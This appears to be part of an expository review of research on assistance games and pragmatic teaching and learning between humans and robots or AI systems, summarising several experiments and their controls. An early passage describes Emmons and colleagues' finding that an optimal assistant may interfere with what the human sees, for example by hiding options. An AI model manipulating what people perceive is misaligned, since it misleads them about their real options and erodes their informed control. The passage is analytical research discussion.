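In one example, a human wants to install one of ten versions of a program. Only some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The assistant can check which ones work, but she can't, and it can communicate only by hiding entries from her list of available versions. If six versions are available and two of them work, a random pick from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant hides the four that don't work, any pick succeeds. She doesn't need to know about a code, because she can choose correctly even if she thinks the list simply shows what is available.

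It is harder for the human to signal without a code. In another example, she cares a lot whether her computing jobs run on graphics chips or ordinary processors, and only slightly about the processor's brand. The assistant will later choose between the two kinds of chip for her, but first she has to choose between two machines that both use ordinary processors. If she picks the brand she likes, the assistant learns nothing about her stronger preference. The players could agree that picking machine 1 means "I prefer graphics chips". This would be optimal, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because she would have to ignore which of the two machines she prefers. Starting from literal behaviour doesn't help either, since a literal human would choose only by brand.

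If she simply picks the machine she likes better, the assistant's best response is to make one of the two look like a graphics machine and see which she chooses. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of policies in some games involves either the human giving up immediate reward to signal her preferences or the assistant interfering with what she sees. They call the assistant's behavior interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it. But a human who takes what she sees at face value would still be wrong about her options.

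The dilemma remains if only the assistant can send messages, but disappears if the human can too, because she can then state her preference and choose whichever machine she likes. Emmons and colleagues add that messages take time and effort, and that people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other.

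## Has it worked in trained agents and with language?

In the games described so far, the players could work out each other's policies exactly. A trained robot has to interpret its teacher while it is still learning the task, and a person who talks to a robot uses words that already have meanings. Researchers have tested teaching and pragmatic inference in both settings, with programs and people as teachers.

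### Teaching a robot arm to arrange blocks

The 2022 experiments in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* used two simulated robot arms, one as the teacher and one as the learner. The arms moved three coloured blocks to reach any of 35 possible goals, including stacks and pyramids. The teacher and learner were both trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success.

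One demonstration can fit several goals. If the red and green blocks are close together and the blue one is further away, moving the blue block next to the red one fits both "blue close to red" and "all three close together". The naive teacher gave this demonstration for both goals. For "blue close to red", the pedagogical teacher instead moved the red block to the blue one, leaving the green block behind.

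The pedagogical teacher learned this through an extra reward. Each time it reached a goal during training, it computed which goal an observer would infer from its movements, and it received the reward if that inference was right. In 500 ambiguous situations, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

The learner sees a demonstration and uses Bayes' rule, asking how likely it would have been to move like that itself under each goal. The teacher then tells it whether it guessed correctly. The pragmatic learner also earns an extra reward whenever it can infer its own goal from its own movements. These are the averages over five training runs, first for how often the learner inferred the right goal and then for how often it could reach a given goal:

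| Teacher | Learner | Infers goal (100 demonstrations per goal) | Reaches goal (100) | Infers goal (1,000) | Reaches goal (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naive | literal | 31% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| naive | pragmatic | 61% | 85% | 76% | 97% |
| pedagogical | literal | 50% | 63% | 80% | 95% |
| pedagogical | pragmatic | 69% | 89% | 85% | 97% |

With few demonstrations, changing the learner helped more than changing the teacher. With many demonstrations, changing the teacher helped more, and changing only the learner made almost no difference to its inferences.

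The second row can differ from Milli and Dragan's ranking, in which a pragmatic robot never beats a literal one if the human isn't teaching, because that ranking assumes the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The literal learner here is not, because it judges the teacher's movements by its own unfinished skills. "Pragmatic" also means something different here, since neither program has a model of the other. The pragmatic learner practises moving in ways that reveal its goal, and because it uses its own policy to interpret the teacher, it comes to expect the same of the teacher. The extra reward also made it much better at reaching goals, so some of the improvement in its inferences may come from skill.

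### The examples a teacher passed over

In *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021) built a learner that models its teacher. It has to learn a list of numbers, such as the weights of a reward function. There are infinitely many possible lists, so Sinkhorn iteration is impractical.

On each round, the teacher receives 20 random examples and picks the one that would bring an ordinary learner closest to the true weights. The ordinary learner takes one small step that makes its weights fit the example better. The teacher-aware learner takes this step and adds a second one, towards weights that would have made the teacher more likely to pick this example from the 20:

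ν ← ν − η g − 2βη² (g − ḡ).

Here ν is the learner's list of weights and η is the step size. The gradient g is the direction that would increase the error on the chosen example, so the learner moves the opposite way. ḡ is the average gradient over all 20 examples, weighted by the probability the learner assigns to the teacher picking each one. β is how reliably the learner expects the teacher to pick the best example.

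Suppose the learner has two weights. The chosen example pushes both up by 1, and the average example pushes the first up by 1 and the second by only 0.2. With η = 0.001 and β = 10,000, which are typical of the experiments, the first weight rises by 0.001 and the second by 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.017. The second rises more because most of the examples the teacher passed over would have taught the learner little about it.

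When the teacher was a program, the teacher-aware learner learned much faster than the ordinary learner in tests that included regression, image classification and IRL on an 8-by-8 grid. The ordinary learner had the same helpful teacher but did only a little better than learners that received random examples. The teacher-aware learner kept its lead even when it saw just one of the examples the teacher passed over each round.

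However, the teacher-aware learner also took larger steps. In the example above, it moved the second weight 17 times as far as the ordinary learner would have. Yuan and colleagues gave both learners the same η, so an ordinary learner with a larger η might have closed some of the gap.

They then replaced the program with people. Each participant saw a 5-by-5 map of good, bad and neutral tiles and taught both learners about it. On each turn, the participant saw what the learner believed about the tiles and ten squares, each with an arrow pointing in the right direction, and picked the most helpful arrow. The teacher-aware learner did significantly better than the other learner on all the maps, though not as well as it had with the program, whose behavior it assumed. It gained nothing from its assumptions when a random process picked the arrows, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the learner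 overinterpreting the choices.

Every arrow was correct, so the learner could not mistake a signal for a preference, just as with Cakmak and Lopes's teachers.

### Showing the teacher what the robot believes

The people in that experiment could see the learner's beliefs, which a robot's user normally can't. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a robot can make up for this by explaining itself. In the study's game, 135 people each directed three simulated robot scouts across an unknown map. Only the person knew how important each of four goals was: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. In each round, every scout proposed a path and the person accepted or rejected it.

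The scouts learned from these answers with a version of the teacher-aware method. They assumed that an accepted path probably fitted the person's values, and that the person chose, from eight possible patterns of answers, the one that would do most to correct the scouts' estimate of those values.

One group of 45 people saw only the proposed paths. A second group also saw a brief explanation of each path, such as that it was among the best 1% for saving time. A third group saw a fuller explanation that included what the scouts currently thought important. Kendall's τ measured how well the scouts ranked the four goals, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The groups scored 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. If there are no ties, these scores correspond to putting 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

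Without explanations the scouts learned little, and brief explanations were enough to improve people's answers. The improvement may not have come from people knowing what the scouts believed, because a brief explanation also tells people what a path is good for, which they need to know to answer sensibly. The third group estimated the scouts' beliefs more accurately than the second, but the scouts learned no more from it (the difference between 0.4 and 0.5 was not significant). Yuan and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy to use the extra detail, or that eight possible answers were too few to express it.

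All three groups taught the same learner, so the experiment measures the value of explanations but does not show whether scouts that expected teaching learned more than literal scouts would have.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a human who must infer the robot's belief from its actions. She keeps 100 guesses about that belief and, after each robot action, gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. In the largest kitchens tested, with eight and ten recipes, this human and robot earned more than pairs using three other methods.

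The comparison does not isolate the effect of the human's guesses, because the simulated human also changed with the method. She planned with the team's joint values when a method supplied them, and otherwise used her own values and ignored what the robot would do. The robot also plans as though her estimate of its belief were already correct, so it does not account for errors in that estimate.

The human's estimate matched the robot's belief sooner when she was more rational, after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5 and 80 at β = 10. But the robot ended up more confident in her true goal at β = 5 than at β = 10. Li and colleagues infer that a highly rational human produces fewer informative actions. Hadfield-Menell's navigation experiment also favoured an intermediate β, although there β described how rational the robot expected the human to be.

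### Telling someone what to do, or what is good

Words let a teacher choose how general to make her lesson. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studied this choice in a task where a listener picks mushrooms. A mushroom's color adds 2 (green), 0 (red) or −2 (blue) to its value, and its texture adds 1 (spotted), 0 (solid) or −1 (striped). The listener does not know these values and will visit H patches, picking one of three mushrooms in each. The speaker knows the values but can see only the first patch.

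The speaker can give an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue is worth −2". A literal listener follows an instruction if the mushroom it names is available and otherwise picks at random. From a description, he learns the value of one feature and treats the others as worth 0 on average. The speaker is Boltzmann-rational and values an utterance by the reward the listener will collect, not by how accurate it makes his beliefs.

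Suppose the first patch holds a spotted red mushroom, a solid blue one and a striped blue one. The listener's average reward per patch would be:

| She says | 1 patch | 4 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| "take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "blue is worth −2" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "green is worth 2" | −1.33 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

The instruction is best for a single patch. The fact about green is useless in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but it is the best of the three over ten patches. A pragmatic listener can therefore take an instruction as evidence that the speaker was thinking only of the patch in front of her, and should not generalise much from it. If he doesn't know H, he can keep a belief over pairs of a reward function and a value of H, much like the robot that was unsure whether the walker on the lawn was teaching.

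The researchers asked people to advise tourists who would visit one, two or four patches. The 99 participants whose answers they kept picked 2,772 messages from menus and never saw what the tourists did. Nearly all of them used both kinds of message, and they favoured instructions for one patch and descriptions for more. Simulated listeners then interpreted the messages:

| Listener | Reward per future patch |
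|---|---|
| literal | 0.79 |
| pragmatic, always assumes 1 patch | 0.83 |
| pragmatic, always assumes 4 patches | 0.91 |
| pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 |
| pragmatic, infers the number of patches | 0.94 |

A listener who knew every value would earn 1.75. All five listeners heard the same messages, so their scores differ only because they interpreted them differently. Even the pragmatic listeners with a fixed and often wrong H beat the literal one. Milli and Dragan's warning about pragmatic robots concerns people who aren't teaching, but everyone in this experiment was trying to help.

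The listener who inferred H did slightly better than the one who knew it, and the difference was statistically clear. Participants did not quite follow the model, so the true H was not always the value that best explained their messages. They were also more honest than the model predicts. A speaker who cares only about the listener's reward would sometimes exaggerate and say that spotted mushrooms are worth 2, but people often gave the true value of 1 even when it led to less reward. The pragmatic listeners in this experiment gained mainly from instructions, and a listener who expected honesty could learn more from people's descriptions.

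The researchers set the speaker's reliability to β = 3 because that value worked best on these same messages. This favours the pragmatic listeners a little, but fitting one number to 2,772 messages is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.15.

They also gave each listener's conclusions to a program that kept learning by trial and error. Over 25 choices, a program with no advice scored 12.14 points below perfect play. Interpreting advice literally cut this gap to 10.23 points, and the best pragmatic interpretation cut it to 9.42, so most of the improvement came from having any advice at all.

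### Features a person doesn't mention

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of options. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also asked people which features mattered to each choice and took a feature's omission as a sign that it didn't matter.

Suppose a person prefers a heavy green mushroom to a lightweight blue one and mentions only colour. The method then adds an invented comparison with the weights swapped, in which a lightweight green mushroom beats a heavy blue one. If there are six features and the person mentions two, one answer can produce up to 15 extra comparisons.

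This can mislead the learner when a feature matters only a little. If she values green at 2 points and heaviness at 1, both comparisons above are correct, because colour matters more to her than weight. But she prefers the heavy mushroom in one comparison and the light one in the other, so the learner concludes that weight is irrelevant. It then has no basis for choosing between a heavy green mushroom and a light green one, although she prefers the heavy one.

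Peng and colleagues tested the method on simulated answers about mushrooms, on descriptions of flight preferences that people had written for an earlier study, and with 36 people who each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. In the flight test, the language model GPT-4 converted each description into a list of the features that mattered. In all three tests, the full method learned an accurate reward function from fewer comparisons than RLHF did. In the mushroom tests, its advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered, because the method could then infer the most from the features left unmentioned.

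The full method also received more information from people than RLHF did, because it had their descriptions and their preferences about individual features, while RLHF had only their choices. Peng and colleagues did not test a literal learner, which would get the same descriptions but infer nothing about the features the descriptions left out. Their closest test was a simulated comparison in which a version with feature preferences but no descriptions did slightly worse than the full method.

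People did not find the longer questions significantly harder or more frustrating than plain comparisons, or take significantly longer to answer them. But 12 people answered each type of question, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### When the helper already knows the goal

Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, reversed the usual assistance game. A designer knows that a user wants to reach some fruit behind locked doors. The designer also knows which key opens which door, but the user doesn't, and the keys look identical. The designer can help only by choosing which tray to leave each key on.

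A literal designer puts the key wherever it makes the user's walk shortest, and a literal user guesses that a key opens the nearest door. A pragmatic designer also considers what the user will infer from the key's location, and a pragmatic user assumes that such a designer chose the tray. In one room, a key lies on a tray halfway between two doors. A literal user considers both doors equally likely, but people favoured door 2, as the pragmatic model does, because a helpful designer would have used a tray on the left if the key opened door 1.

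Sixty people placed keys, and 50 others judged which doors the keys opened:

| | Correlation with literal model | Correlation with pragmatic model |
|---|---|---|
| designers' placements | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| users' judgements | 0.91 | 0.95 |

People clearly placed keys to be informative. The evidence that users interpreted them pragmatically is weaker, since the literal model predicts their judgements well and the uncertainty ranges of the two correlations overlap. Ying and colleagues also fitted each model's settings to the same data they used to score it, and the pragmatic designer has more settings.

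Nobody in this game learned a reward function, so it doesn't test value alignment. It does suggest that people can plan around another person's inferences without practice, which users of a pragmatic robot would need to do. Ying and colleagues contrast their game with assistance games, and they count a 2024 model of pragmatic instruction following by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues as an assistance game.

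### Which learners got the same lessons?

To measure what pragmatic inference adds, a researcher has to give a literal learner the same teacher and compare the two. Only some of the experiments did this:

| Study | Teachers | Literal learner with the same teacher? |
|---|---|---|
| *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* | programs | yes |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2021 | programs and people | yes |
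| Yuan and colleagues, 2022 | people | no |
| Sumers and colleagues, 2022 | people | yes, on recorded messages |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | programs and people | no, the RLHF learner got less information |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | programs | no, the simulated human changed too |

The pragmatic learner did better in all three experiments that had the control, but "the same teacher" meant different things in them. Sumers and colleagues replayed identical messages, which isolates the effect of interpretation but leaves out how people adjust when they see a robot respond. In the 2021 experiment with human teachers, each person taught both learners live and could see their progress. A person might pick better arrows for a learner that is catching on, so the gain there includes any change in the teaching as well as the effect of the learner's inferences. Replaying the arrows chosen for one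 learner to the other would separate the two effects.

The experiments also lack people who were only pursuing their own goal, as half the participants in Ho and colleagues' tile experiment were. The block-stacking experiment included a naive program, and the 2021 experiment included a random process for picking arrows, but every person who supplied lessons knew that their answers were meant to inform someone.
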